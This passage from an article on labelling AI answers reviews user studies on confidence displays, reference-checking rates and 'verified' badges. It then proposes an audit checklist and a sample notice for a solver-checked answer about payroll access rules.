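| Incorrect answer | 3.62 |

The confidence level changed the ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. Both effects were small, and high confidence raised the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. After learning whether the answer was right, participants who had seen high confidence lost more trust on average (0.57 points) than those who had seen low confidence (0.41).

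The researchers also interviewed eight people, who interpreted "confidence" differently. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One believed that a very confident system had already verified its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

In a survey of 1,000 users by the same team, 94.7% reported checking some but not all chatbot answers. Direct observation suggests people check a given answer much less often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4.0, even for systems with less accurate references.

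Explanations and displays of uncertainty can also make people less careful. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge an AI-generated answer. People relied on the AI more and trusted it more when given a language model's explanation than when given the source document alone, though they did not trust the explanation itself any more than the document. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), one way of displaying uncertainty raised people's self-reported reliance on AI from 0.675 to 0.743.

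*Verified, not generated* (2026) examined a real "verified" label on AI-generated study materials that an expert had checked for a university course. Students took the label to mean they could rely on the materials, and their trust was in the person who had checked them, whom they knew from tutorials. The study warns that such a label can stay in place after the checking has become superficial, for instance because there is too much material to check in the time available. It recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when.

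None of these studies tested a label on a solver's answer, but they still give good reasons to avoid a bare "verified" badge, because users could easily assume it covers the formalisation and the explanation. Important limits should be in the visible text, since most people will not open a link.

### An audit list and a notice for the user

Before relying on a system of this kind, a buyer or reviewer should ask for the following:

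1. The share of formalisations that people judged unfaithful, measured on questions from the system's real users, with the number of cases.
2. The rules in plain language, with links to their sources, the date of the last review and the reviewer's name.
3. The name and version of the checker, evidence that it reads the same formula as the solver, and its result on a certificate it should reject.
4. The number of answers that reached users without a completed check, and how the system labelled them.
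5. Confirmation that a program prints the conclusion. If a language model writes it, the reviewer needs error rates for both neutral and hostile input.
6. Two separate figures for approvals: the share that were wrong, and the share of correct answers that the system approved.
7. A test in which ordinary users explain what they think the label covers.

For the original payroll question, the notice could read as follows.

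| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Answer | No. Under the three rules below, no contractor can read payroll files. |
| Question checked | Do the written access rules allow a contractor to read payroll files? |
| Rules assumed | Anyone who can read payroll files is in Finance. Everyone in Finance is vetted. Contractors are not vetted. |
| Check made | A solver found that the rules do not allow this, and a separate program confirmed its proof. The rules do allow for contractors and for people who read payroll files. |
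| Not checked | Whether these rules are complete and up to date, and whether the file server enforces them. |
| Please tell us if you know of | A payroll reader outside Finance, an unvetted person in Finance, or a vetted contractor. The rules above would then be wrong, and the answer could change. |

An ordinary program can print the whole notice from stored records. It gets the three people in the last row by removing each rule in turn and using the solver to find a case that the remaining rules permit. An officer who knows about the engineer with emergency access now has a specific reason to mention it.
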